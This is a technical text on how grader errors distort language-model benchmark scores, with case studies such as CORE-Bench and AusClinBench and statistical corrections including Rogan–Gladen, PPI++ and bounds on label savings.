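When nobody audits the responses that pass, most defects can go unnoticed, as happened with the coffee-ordering agent. Zhang and colleagues compared people's reviews of test conversations with the agent's automatic release check. In one batch, the check caught two of the nine recurring problems that people identified, a recall of 22% (95% interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the check reported none. They estimated recall across all batches at roughly 18%.

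Recall here means the share of known problems that the check caught, so it corresponds to specificity. But the researchers counted different things in different batches, and recurring problems are not the same as individual wrong responses. A recall of about 0.2 is therefore only a rough guide to specificity.

It also does not measure how well the grading model could detect faults. The model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the shopping cart or order confirmation, such as an agent ignoring a customer's confirmation. The scoring form had no category for such problems, and the model marked 113 of them under "brand voice".

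The release check did not use the grader's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not reply or broke a fixed rule in the code. An audit should therefore compare human labels with both the grader's original output and the pipeline's final result, to find the stage at which the pipeline misses errors.

The check reported no failures in the batch of 100 conversations, which is almost no evidence about how often the agent failed. The result puts an upper limit of 3.7% on how often the check reports a failure, not on how often one occurs. If the check catches a share q0 of failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 3.7%/q0. That is 18.5% if q0 is 0.2, and there is no limit if q0 is 3.7% or less. The check caught none of the 23 known defects, so its q0 could be zero.

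Grading more conversations would not help, because a check that cannot detect a fault will report zero faults in any number of conversations. People would have to label a random sample of the conversations that passed. If they found no failures in 100 of them, and their labels were reliable, the true failure rate among passed conversations would be at most about 3.7%.

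## Telling grader error from a reasoning failure

An evaluation pipeline usually records only that a response was marked wrong. An analyst may later attribute the failure to missing knowledge, poor planning or faulty reasoning. If the analysis has no category for grader errors, the analyst will count them under one of these.

### Wording mistaken for reasoning

For *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) wrote 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidises. Each model answered every question twice, first with the question alone and then with the text of the relevant rule. A program accepted only answers that matched the key exactly. When a model was wrong without the rule, Epstein called it a recall failure if the model was right with the rule and a reasoning failure if it was still wrong.

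Asking the model the same question twice filters out most random grader errors but not systematic ones. Suppose a checker rejects 5% of correct answers, and a model answers correctly both times. If the checker's errors are random, it rejects both answers only 0.25% of the time. If its errors depend on wording and the model words its answer the same way each time, it rejects both 5% of the time, and all of these cases are wrongly counted as reasoning failures.

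In an early version with 25 models, 168 of 3,042 model-question pairs were counted as reasoning failures. Epstein inspected the questions behind most of them and found that models had often given the right answer in different words. The checker rejected "the entire limb" because the key was "entire_limb", and "only if clinically necessary" because the key was "clinically necessary".

Epstein then added a fixed list of options to nine of these questions and reran every model on them. Reasoning failures on the nine questions fell from 107 to 16. The other 61 failures were on questions he did not rerun, so the total fell from 168 to 77.

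The drop of 91 is not a count of grader errors, because recognising an answer in a list is easier than producing one. Epstein notes that he cannot separate this effect from grader error with his data. A program that ignores differences in capitals, underscores, dashes and leading articles recovers 25 of the 107 pairs, so wording explains at least those. Most of the others differ by paraphrase, and a person would have to read the original answers to judge them.

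Some failures remained after the change. One question depends on a rule that applies "unless there are exceptional circumstances". Even with the rule in the prompt, 13 of 28 models chose the option stating that no exception applies, and differences in wording cannot explain that choice.

### The scaffold's share and the grader's

About two thirds of Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, came from a change of scaffold (the software that lets a model run commands and read files), and about one third came from corrections to the grading. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 note by the team that runs the leaderboard, reports that Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the team's standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78% with Anthropic's Claude Code. Correcting the grading by hand then raised the score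 to 95%.

This split depends on the order of the changes, because the team published no corrected score for the 42% run. If the checker made no errors in that run, the scaffold's effect under correct grading would be about 53 points instead of 36.

The checker's main fault was that it sometimes rejected answers over tiny numerical differences. The benchmark's makers had run each task three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall. When all three runs gave the same number, the interval shrank to that number and left no room for variation. The checker also rejected answers based on valid readings of ambiguous tasks or on valid methods that the makers had not expected.

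The team marked eight such tasks correct and removed another because its dataset was no longer online. In the two real failures, the agent could not resolve conflicts between software packages or identify the relevant results. The makers had not noticed most of the grading faults earlier, when the best agents solved only about 20% of the tasks.

The scaffold's effect also varied between models, as the scores before any correction show:

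| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

With CORE-Agent alone, Opus 4.5 would have looked weaker than the older Opus 4.1. Each figure comes from a single run. The percentages are consistent with a test of 45 tasks, so Opus 4.1's 9-point drop amounts to only four tasks.

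On the official *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, only the run of Opus 4.5 with Claude Code has a manually corrected score, 95.5%. Correction might raise Sonnet 4.5's score too, so the fair comparison for now is between their uncorrected scores, 77.8% for Opus and 62.2% for Sonnet.

### A disputed collapse

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reported that the accuracy of reasoning models fell to nearly zero once puzzles passed a certain size. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) attributed this collapse to the test. Some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible because they had six or more pairs of people and a boat that held three, but the scoring program counted every response to them as a failure.

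Lawsen also argued that models cut their answers short in Tower of Hanoi, where the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk. When he asked instead for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, the models did well. He acknowledged that he had run too few trials for a firm result. Writing a well-known program is also a different task from carrying out its steps.

Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles and the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles from their revised paper but kept their conclusion. In the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 255 moves, models typically made their first mistake around move 40, well within the length limit. Most models also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

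Later tests supported parts of both arguments. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles. The model reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three. In Tower of Hanoi it failed at around eight disks, even when it had to write only a few moves at a time. *LEAD* (2026) found that o4-mini, another model of that period, mostly failed at Tower of Hanoi by choosing the wrong move. The impossible puzzles had therefore produced false failures, but the models also made real mistakes.

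### Running a strategy that is known to work

A program could have found the impossible river-crossing puzzles before any model attempted them. With six pairs, there are at most 2^13, or 8,192, positions to search, because each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either bank.

Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for every task and confirming that it passes all the graders. This shows that the task can be solved and that the graders accept at least one correct response. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents in some of its tasks were instructed to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. A reference solution that reached exactly the stated score would have exposed the mismatch.

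In an interactive test, the script plays the whole game. For Twenty Questions, the script could use a table of 500 objects and their properties to choose the question that splits the remaining objects most evenly. If the table has enough properties to tell the objects apart within 20 questions, the script should win every game. Any losses then come from the oracle, the grader or a mismatch between the table and the oracle's facts. If the script wins only 70 of 100 games, a tested model's score of 60% is weak evidence of poor strategy.

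A player that rechecks doubtful answers might outscore the script, so the script's score is not a strict ceiling. The script may also have an advantage over a model if the oracle answers the script's uniform questions more accurately than questions in the model's own phrasing. Using phrasings from saved games makes the test more realistic.

A reference solution can also pass an unfair test if its author knows the hidden requirements. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for AI agents, found that some tasks asked for a script without saying where to save it, although the tests looked in only one place. Someone who knew the tests would have saved it there. Another person should therefore write the solution from the instructions alone, in several answer forms. The evaluator should also confirm that a script known to be wrong fails the tests.

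### Replacing the answerer's replies

To measure how much a simulated answerer's errors lower a model's score, an evaluator can rerun the test with correct replies from a person or a program. Correcting the replies in a finished dialogue is not enough, because the model might have asked different questions after a different reply.

If the score rises from 50% to 65%, the answerer's errors had lowered it by about 15 points, and the other 35 points of failures come from the tested model or the grader. The true replies should have the same format as the originals, because a person who adds explanations gives the model extra help. The evaluator should also repeat the original test, since scores vary between runs. When Epstein ran one model twice under identical conditions, 8 of 284 results changed.

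If giving the model true replies doesn't raise its score, the simulated answerer is probably not the main problem. This test gives more direct evidence than checking a sample of replies, the method that largely ruled out the oracles as the source of error in MT-InfoSeek and FALSIFYBENCH.

### Regrading saved responses

When a different grader scores the same saved responses, any change in the score comes from the grading. Hasan and Lwowski (2026) did this in *Same Outputs, Different Scores* with five models that read both images and text. One of their tests, MMAD, includes yes-or-no questions about whether an industrial part is defective.

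When a response has no clear option letter, the official MMAD scorer picks the option with the most similar spelling. One response was only "The object is a nail", and the scorer matched it to "Yes" and marked it correct. Hasan and Lwowski compared this rule with one that marks all such responses wrong.

| Tested model | Closest spelling | Unclear responses marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 65.6% | 44.4% |
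| Llama 3.2 11B | 74.1% | 52.2% |

The other three models always gave a clear letter, so their scores did not change. But clear letters do not always prevent disagreement, since one reasoning model's score moved by 9.5 points depending on which of several matching letters in the response the scorer used.

Swapping graders can show that they disagree, but not which one is right. Hasan and Lwowski had people label 110 of the unclear MMAD responses without seeing the correct answers or the scorers' verdicts. According to these labels, the model committed to an option in only 23% of the responses and to the correct option in 17%. The spelling rule marked 72% correct and the strict rule marked none correct, so the strict rule was closer to the human labels but still too harsh.

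A grader's effect is harder to isolate when a comparison changes other things too. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, report that GPT-5.6-Sol scored 32.3% on 70 problems from the physics benchmark CritPt under the usual evaluation, and 82.6% on 56 of those problems under their own evaluation, before repairing any questions. They attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation. But they also collected new responses and wrote their own reference answers, so the gap does not measure the grader's effect alone.

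### Having experts read the failures

Experts who read failed responses need a "no error" option, because otherwise they have to assign a type of mistake even to correct answers. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) gave three engineers the same 137 answers that its checker had marked wrong. The engineers chose the first category that applied from a list that ran from invented facts, through wrong assumptions and formulas, to calculation errors. They could also choose "no error".

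By majority vote, 7 of the 137 answers (5%) had no error, 87 had only a calculation error, and 39 (28%) had a conceptual error, meaning an invented fact, a wrong assumption or a wrong formula. Most of the failures were therefore real. The strongest of the four models had no error in 2 of its 19 answers, and the weakest had none in 4 of its 40, so these small samples show no clear trend with ability.

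Engineers also read samples of the checker's verdicts on other answers. They judged the answer correct in 8 of 86 readings of "incorrect" verdicts, and incorrect in 6 of 166 readings of "correct" verdicts. In 4 of those 8 readings, the checker had mistaken a position number at the end of a list for the answer.

Ansari and colleagues found almost the opposite in physics. On three benchmarks that draw on existing exercises and exams, their experts attributed only 4 of 152 failures to the model and the rest to the grader or the benchmark's materials. In one case, the grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is equal.

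Part of the difference comes from how the two teams chose failures. Gull and colleagues drew theirs at random from each model's wrong answers. Ansari and colleagues examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed on every attempt, where systematic grader errors and faulty questions are concentrated. Their 97% is therefore not the share of all failures that were false. The benchmarks also differ, since ENGTRACE computes its reference answers with code that experts had checked.

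An expert reading should separate grader errors from faulty questions, because both can raise a corrected score. Multiplying GPT-5.6-Sol's average scores by the number of questions shows how:

| Benchmark | Before correction | After correction | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5% of 100 | 90.2% of 87 | 26.5 | 78.5 |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% of 100 | 94.6% of 74 | 13 | 70 |
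| HLE-Physics | 47.3% of 202 | 78.7% of 116 | 95.5 | 91 |

On the first two benchmarks, the model received credit for many more answers after the grading changed. On HLE-Physics, the number of correct answers fell slightly, but the score rose because the test had 86 fewer questions.

### Signs of grader error

Some patterns in the results suggest grader error, but each can have another explanation.

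**Strong models give the same "wrong" answer.** On one question about rheumatic fever, 19 of 28 models gave the same treatment period, and Epstein's program marked them wrong. The models were right, because the answer key came from a 2017 review that a newer guideline had replaced. But models can also share outdated knowledge. On a question about a recently changed vaccine recommendation, 25 of the 28 gave the old rule, and all 28 answered correctly once they had the new rule. An evaluator should check the original source instead of relying on how many models agree.

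**Failures are concentrated in one form of answer.** The checker may be unable to parse that form, as with Epstein's free-text answers. But the form may also be more common on harder problems, or when the model has no answer. In the MMAD sample, 77% of the responses without a clear letter did not choose any option. Submitting correct answers rewritten in the suspect form tests whether the checker contributes to the failures.

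**When models level off at the same score**, the same grading faults may be lowering all their scores, but the models may also share a real weakness or an unsuitable scaffold. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 42% and 44% on CORE-Bench with CORE-Agent, but a different scaffold put them 16 points apart with the same grader.

**When every attempt at a task fails**, the task may be broken. Anthropic says this is usually the cause when the strongest models have a 0% pass rate over many attempts. But the vaccine question also had a 0% pass rate without the rule, and the question was sound. A reference solution that passes makes a broken task less likely.

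### Blaming the grader for real failures

Looking for grader errors only among rejected responses can make a score less accurate. Suppose a grader accepts 600 of 1,000 responses, of which 30 are wrong, and rejects 400, of which 20 are correct. The true accuracy is 59%. Correcting only the mistaken rejections raises the score from 60% to 62%, which is further from the true accuracy.

Checking only one model's failures can also favour that model. On HLE-Physics, Ansari and colleagues looked for faulty questions only among those that GPT-5.6-Sol always failed. Faulty questions that it passed but Claude Fable 5 failed would have stayed in the test. The two models scored 47.3% and 47.0% before the correction, and GPT-5.6-Sol led by 3 points afterwards. The method may have contributed to that lead.

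A checker can also seem too strict when a wrong answer is close to the reference. On six types of ENGTRACE problem, many wrong answers were within 5% of the reference. Gull and colleagues showed engineers an example of each type, and all the engineers agreed that the question had only one correct answer and that the model's answer was wrong.

Other answers are marked incorrect because they lack the required precision, which is neither a grader error nor a failure of engineering reasoning. ENGTRACE's five strongest models received 126 "incorrect" verdicts, and 38 of these were for answers that were within 0.2% of the reference but lacked the digits the question required. Those 38 verdicts were correct under the question's rules, but an analyst should count them separately as precision failures.

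## Correcting scores and comparisons for grader error

An evaluator who has measured a grader's error rates can invert the raw-score formula to estimate how many responses were actually correct. This removes the grader's average error but makes the score less certain. It can also make a comparison between models worse if the evaluator applies error rates measured on one model to another.

### Inverting the raw score

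The average raw score is p = (1 − q0) + J·t. Solving for the true accuracy gives

t = (p + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1)

This estimator subtracts the floor, 1 − q0, from the observed score and divides the result by J. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model graders.

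Suppose a grader accepts 815 of 1,000 responses. In the calibration set, it accepted 180 of 200 correct responses and rejected 95 of 100 wrong ones, so q1 = 0.90, q0 = 0.95 and J = 0.85. The corrected score is (0.815 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85, or 90%.

The variance of the corrected score has three terms. With n graded responses, and a calibration set of m1 correct and m0 wrong responses, it is about

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + t²·q1(1 − q1)/m1]/J²

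| Source of uncertainty | Term | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Number of graded responses | 0.000151 | 29% |
| Specificity | 0.000005 | 1% |
| Sensitivity | 0.000365 | 70% |

The terms add up to 0.00052. Dividing by J² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.7 points, so the 95% margin is 5.3 points, compared with 2.4 for the raw score. Lee and colleagues also give a version of the interval adjusted for small samples, which here runs from 85% to 96%.

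### Which responses to label

Uncertainty in sensitivity matters most here because the model is right 90% of the time. The formula multiplies that uncertainty by t², which is 0.81, and the uncertainty in specificity by (1 − t)², which is 0.01. Labelling another 100 wrong responses would leave the margin at 5.3 points, while labelling another 100 correct ones would reduce it to 4.6. Having the grader mark more responses, even an unlimited number, would reduce the margin only to 4.4. For a model that is right 10% of the time, the weights are reversed, and most of the labels should go to wrong responses.

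Lee and colleagues' allocation rule would assign 259 of the 300 labels to correct responses and 41 to wrong ones. This reduces the margin to 4.9 points without adding any labels. The rule is approximate because it uses the raw score in place of the unknown true accuracy. The exact optimum is 278 and 22, which gives almost the same margin.

People could also skip the grader and label 300 random responses from this model themselves. If they found 90% correct, the margin would be 3.4 points, narrower than the corrected score's. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats human labels alone, assuming that the grader marks a very large number of responses. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.85 when true accuracy is 50%, the most favourable case, and about 0.93 when it is 90%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition,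 although Claude Opus 4.6 was close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator is therefore most useful when labels already exist, for instance from an earlier test, but nobody has labelled the new responses.

### Adjusting a human average

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the human labels instead. People label a random sample of the tested model's responses, and the grader marks both that sample and the rest. The estimate is

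human average on the sample + λ × (grader's score on the rest − grader's score on the sample)

The bracket shows whether, by the grader's scores, the labelled sample happened to be better or worse than the other responses. In basic PPI, λ is 1. A refinement called PPI++ uses the λ that gives the lowest variance.

Suppose people accept 264 of 300 sampled responses (88%). The grader accepts 237 of the same 300 (79%) and 815 of another 1,000 (81.5%), so its acceptance rate is 2.5 points lower on the sample than on the rest. For this grader the best λ is about 0.39, so the corrected estimate is 88% + 0.39 × 2.5 points, or about 89%.

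*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with an estimator based on the efficient influence function, which statisticians use to find the lowest variance an estimator can reach. The estimator replaces each verdict with the estimated chance that a response with that verdict is correct. At a true accuracy of 90%, about 99% of the responses this grader accepts are correct, and so are 49% of those it rejects, so each accepted response counts as 0.99 and each rejected one as 0.49. With right-or-wrong verdicts, this amounts to weighting human labels by verdict, as in an audit.

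Chen and colleagues prove that PPI++ and the influence-function estimator are equally precise in large samples when verdicts and labels are binary. Their precision can differ for ratings, such as a scale from 1 to 5, because PPI++ assumes a straight-line relation between the rating and true quality, while the influence-function estimator can estimate a separate value for each rating.

Here are the margins for a model with a true accuracy of 90% and the same grader, if people label 300 random responses and the grader alone marks another 1,000.

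| Method | 95% margin in points | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.4 | Labels come from a random sample of this model's responses |
| PPI | 4.1 | The same |
| PPI++ or influence function | 2.8 | The same |
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.8 | The grader's error rates are the same on labelled and unlabelled responses |

Basic PPI is worse than ignoring the grader here, because it gives the grader's verdicts too much weight. With the best λ, PPI++ cannot do worse in large samples than using the human labels alone, because λ, the weight on the verdicts, can shrink towards zero.

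The Rogan–Gladen estimator is less precise, but it still works when the share of correct responses in the calibration set differs from that in the test set. Suppose the 300 labels are for responses from last year's model, which was right 60% of the time, and the grader's error rates are the same for both models. Rogan–Gladen still estimates the new model's accuracy at 90% on average. PPI gives 85.5% and PPI++ about 76%, because both start from the old model's accuracy. Lee and colleagues likewise found that only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased in a simulation where they held the tested model's accuracy at 50% and varied the calibration set's from 25% to 75%.

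Chen and colleagues prefer PPI++ and Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen, but their reasons do not conflict. PPI++ is the better choice when people can label a random sample of the responses being scored. Rogan–Gladen suits labels from a different set of responses, if there is good reason to think the grader's error rates there also hold for the responses being scored.

No method gains much from a weak grader. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to predict which of two responses Chatbot Arena users had preferred, in 414 to 494 comparisons for each pair of models. They used the users' votes on a tenth of the comparisons as labels. The graders' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. The 41 to 49 votes alone would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide, so these graders seem to have added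 no precision.

### A correction in use

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, used the Rogan–Gladen estimator to measure how often reviewers of the same scientific paper raise the same criticism. Human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals gave 65,704 pairs of criticisms. GPT-5.4 marked each pair as similar or not, and people labelled 164 pairs. GPT-5.4 correctly marked 61 of the 70 pairs that people labelled similar (87.1%) and 91 of the 94 that they labelled dissimilar (96.8%).

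Similar pairs made up 43% of the labelled set but only a small share of all the pairs, so the labelled set was not the random sample that basic PPI requires. Rogan–Gladen needs only the two error rates.

After correction, 20.9% of pairs from two AI reviewers were similar, compared with 3.4% from two human reviewers. Reversing the correction gives raw rates of about 20.7% and 6.0%. The correction barely changes the AI rate but nearly halves the human rate, so the ratio of the AI rate to the human rate rises from about 3.4 to about 6.

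The low human rate depends heavily on the grader's specificity, which was estimated from only 94 dissimilar pairs, with three errors. The true false-positive rate could be between about 0.7% and 9%. If it were 6%, every apparent match between two human reviewers could be a grader error. For an outcome this rare, the allocation rule gives about eight dissimilar pairs for each similar one, instead of the 94 dissimilar and 70 similar pairs used.

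Kim and colleagues calculated their intervals with a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many random resamples of the data. They resampled whole papers, because criticisms of the same paper are not independent, and they included the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. For one human and one AI reviewer, the corrected rate was 5.1%, with an interval from 0.3% to 9.0%. The variance formula for the worked example treats every response as independent, so it would have made this interval too narrow.

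### Weak graders and impossible scores

Dividing by J also magnifies errors in the raw score. A one-point error becomes 1.2 points in the corrected score when J is 0.85, and 10 points when J is 0.1.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Mistral Large graded Gemma 3 12B's answers to law questions with a J of only 0.14, and its raw score was more than double the true 33%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate, with error rates measured on Gemma's own responses, was 2%, with an interval from 0% to 38%. PPI++ used the same labels and gave 37%, with an interval from 32% to 42%. When J is small, PPI++ falls back on the average of the human labels, so its interval stays about as narrow as the number of labels allows.

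A corrected score can also fall outside the possible range. If the grader in the worked example gave another model a raw score of 93%, the formula would return 103.5%. Lee and colleagues truncate their intervals at 0% and 100%. Chance can push an estimate slightly past either end, but a value far outside the range means that the error rates used in the correction do not hold for the model being scored. If an evaluator reports only the truncated 100%, readers cannot see that the estimate was out of range.

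### When the error rates are only roughly known

With few labels, an evaluator may know only a range for each error rate. Putting the ends of those ranges into the formula gives a range for the true accuracy. For example, if the raw score is 81.5%, sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95, and specificity is between 0.93 and 0.97, the true accuracy is between about 85% and 96%. Nearly all of that spread comes from the uncertainty in sensitivity. The range does not include chance variation in the raw score.

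Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, build such ranges into a statistical fit. Their method estimates the true accuracy and error rates as the values that make all the observed labels and verdicts most probable, but it considers only error rates within bounds derived from the human labels. If the grader rejected 19 of 20 wrong responses, for example, the method would keep specificity between about 84% and 97%. More labels narrow the bounds.

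The bounds keep the fit from producing implausible error rates, but they introduce some bias when a true rate lies outside them. They are worth using when labels are scarce. If the bounds were fixed and slightly wrong, the bias would stay the same as labels accumulated while the benefit shrank, so a fit without bounds would eventually do better.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe responses, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar estimators. A version that grouped responses by the grader's confidence and fitted each group separately reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. A 9% reduction has about the same effect as adding 10% more labels, so the basic method is a modest improvement. The method uses the same labels for both the bounds and the fit, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not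 cover this.

### At most twice the labels

How many human labels a grader can save depends on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can make the labels worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²) times their number, where

ρ² = J²·t(1 − t)/(p(1 − p))

For the grader in the worked example, ρ² is 0.43 and the limit is 1.76. With unlimited verdicts, 300 labels would be as good as about 530, and with 1,000 extra verdicts they are as good as about 450.

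They then show that ρ² is at most one half, and the limit therefore at most two, when the grader is no better at its task than the tested model. The theorem has these conditions:

- Human labels and grader verdicts are both binary.
- People label a simple random sample of the responses.
- The method is unbiased and uses only the labels and verdicts, without any information about the individual questions.
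- The grader agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model is right.

The last condition compares the grader's ability to mark answers with the tested model's ability to solve problems. An answer checker with a correct reference can agree with people far more often than the tested model solves the problem, and then the limit of two does not apply. A checker with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.98 can make each human label worth up to 11 when the tested model's true accuracy is 70%, but at most 1.5 when it is 99%. A grader that saves a lot of human work on today's models can therefore save very little once models answer almost every question in the benchmark correctly.

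Dorner and colleagues also measured the limit on real data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, they used one model's answers in place of the answer key to grade other models. The limit exceeded two only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 chose between two responses at a time, the limit was below two for every model.

The theorem has partial workarounds. Having the grader report a probability instead of a yes or no raised the savings on MMLU, but they stayed below a factor of two for models about as strong as the grader. If a grader makes half as many mistakes as the tested model, the limit rises from two to four. Sampling easy and hard questions separately can also help, but Dorner and colleagues found that adding a grader to such a design still rarely did better than a factor of two for the strongest models.

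### Sharing error rates between models

Labelling responses from every model is expensive, so it is tempting to measure a grader's error rates once and use them for all models. If models A and B share the same error rates, the floor cancels and the corrected difference is

(pA − pB)/J

Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates cannot change which model is ahead, as long as J is positive. If the raw ranking is wrong, this correction makes the worse model's lead look larger.

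On the biology questions from MMLU-Pro, both graders scored Qwen 2.5 7B above Gemma 3 12B, although Gemma was more accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* corrected the comparison in several ways. It used a third of the questions for calibration, with the answer key in place of human labels. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader.

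| Estimate | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

With the shared error rates, the estimate is further from the truth than the raw difference, and its interval firmly excludes a lead for Gemma. If an evaluator uses B's error rates for A, A's corrected score is wrong by

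[t·(difference in q1) − (1 − t)·(difference in q0)]/J

where t is A's true accuracy, each difference is A's rate minus B's, and J is B's. The grader's sensitivity was 24 points lower for Gemma than for Qwen, its specificity was 5 points lower, and J for Qwen was 0.38. The formula predicts that Gemma's score will be about 46 points too low, and it was 52 points too low.

Using each model's own error rates removes this bias, but J for Gemma was only 0.09, so the interval is too wide to be useful. PPI++ gets the sign right but exaggerates the lead, and its interval misses the true value. PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled responses when J is this small, so the exaggeration probably arose because the calibration questions happened to favour Gemma. PPI++ gave a similar result with the other grader, but this is weak confirmation because both results used the same split of the questions.

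Separate labels for each model are hard to avoid. When PPI++ uses labels from only one model to estimate another's accuracy, it is unbiased only if λ = 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends checking the difference in J between the models, with its confidence interval, before sharing error rates. This check would have given a clear warning on the biology questions, where the difference was −0.29 (interval −0.46 to −0.13). But an interval that includes zero is not enough to justify sharing error rates. On the mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind (interval 3.0 to 15.6).

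J can also be identical when the error rates differ. Suppose the grader has sensitivity q1 = 0.95 and specificity q0 = 0.85 for model A, and q1 = 0.85 and q0 = 0.95 for model B, so J is 0.80 for both. If each model is right 90% of the time, their average raw scores are 87% and 77%. Dividing the 10-point gap by J gives A a 12.5-point lead, even though the models are equally accurate. An evaluator should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately across models.

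When two models answer the same questions, the confidence interval for the difference between their scores should account for the pairing. A bootstrap can do this by resampling questions and keeping both models' responses to each question together.

### Rankings without human labels

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, prove that an evaluator can use even weak graders to rank models correctly without human labels when every response is either right or wrong. If a grader has the same error rates for every model and J is above zero, the average raw scores put the models in the correct order, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the error rates. The true accuracies remain unknown, because many combinations of accuracy and error rates would produce the same scores.

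Their theorem also covers graders whose error rates differ on their own responses, provided there are at least two graders and four tested models. Each grader's error rates must be the same for all other models, and it must be more likely to accept a correct response than a wrong one. In practice, Vossler and colleagues exclude each grader's verdicts on all models from its own family.

The biology result is consistent with this because the theorem assumes equal error rates across models, and the grader's sensitivity in biology was much lower for Gemma than for Qwen. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, so it does not establish how many responses are needed to distinguish two models that perform similarly. Without human labels, the evaluator cannot directly check that the error rates are equal.

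The result fails when there are three or more possible scores, even if the grader treats every model alike. Suppose a response can earn 0, 1 or 2 points. The grader gives model A's responses 0 points 60% of the time and 1 point 40% of the time. It gives model B's responses 0 points 55% of the time and 2 points 45% of the time. If the grader is perfect, A's true average is 0.4 and B's is 0.9, so B is better. But it is also possible that B's scores are all correct, all of A's responses deserve 1 point, and the grader gives 0 points to 60% of responses that deserve 1, whichever model wrote them. A's true average is then 1.0 and B's is still 0.9, so A is better. The grader's scores are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them alone which model is better.

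Vossler and colleagues state their assumptions about the grader as probabilities and check how the ranking changes under different assumptions. Human labels can provide more direct evidence of the grader's errors. Lee and colleagues extend the Rogan–Gladen estimator to scores with several levels, replacing sensitivity and specificity with a table that shows how often responses at each true level receive each score. In a simulation with six levels, 1,000 items and 200 labels, the grader placed about 312 items in a level that truly held 250, and the correction brought the estimate to about 265. Each added level requires estimating more error rates, so rare levels may have to be merged.

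### Modelling the grader with a regression

Measuring separate error rates for every model, difficulty level and answer type soon leaves too few labels in each group. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, proposes a regression instead. In *Skewed Score* (2025), its researchers describe a Bayesian model in which a score depends on the grader (a person or a language model), on the model that wrote the response, and on features such as the response's length. For right-or-wrong verdicts, a simple version is

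log-odds of acceptance = baseline + model effect + grader effect + model-by-grader effect

The log-odds of a share s is the natural logarithm of s/(1 − s). The grader effect measures how lenient the language-model grader is in general, compared with people. The model-by-grader effect measures whether the grader is harsher or more lenient towards one tested model.

Suppose people accept 80% of the responses from both A and B, while the language-model grader accepts 80% of A's and 70% of B's. The log-odds are 1.39 for 80% and 0.85 for 70%, so the model-by-grader effect for B is −0.54. If B writes longer responses, the evaluator can add a term for the effect of length on the grader's decisions. If the effect for B then shrinks towards zero, length explains the apparent bias.

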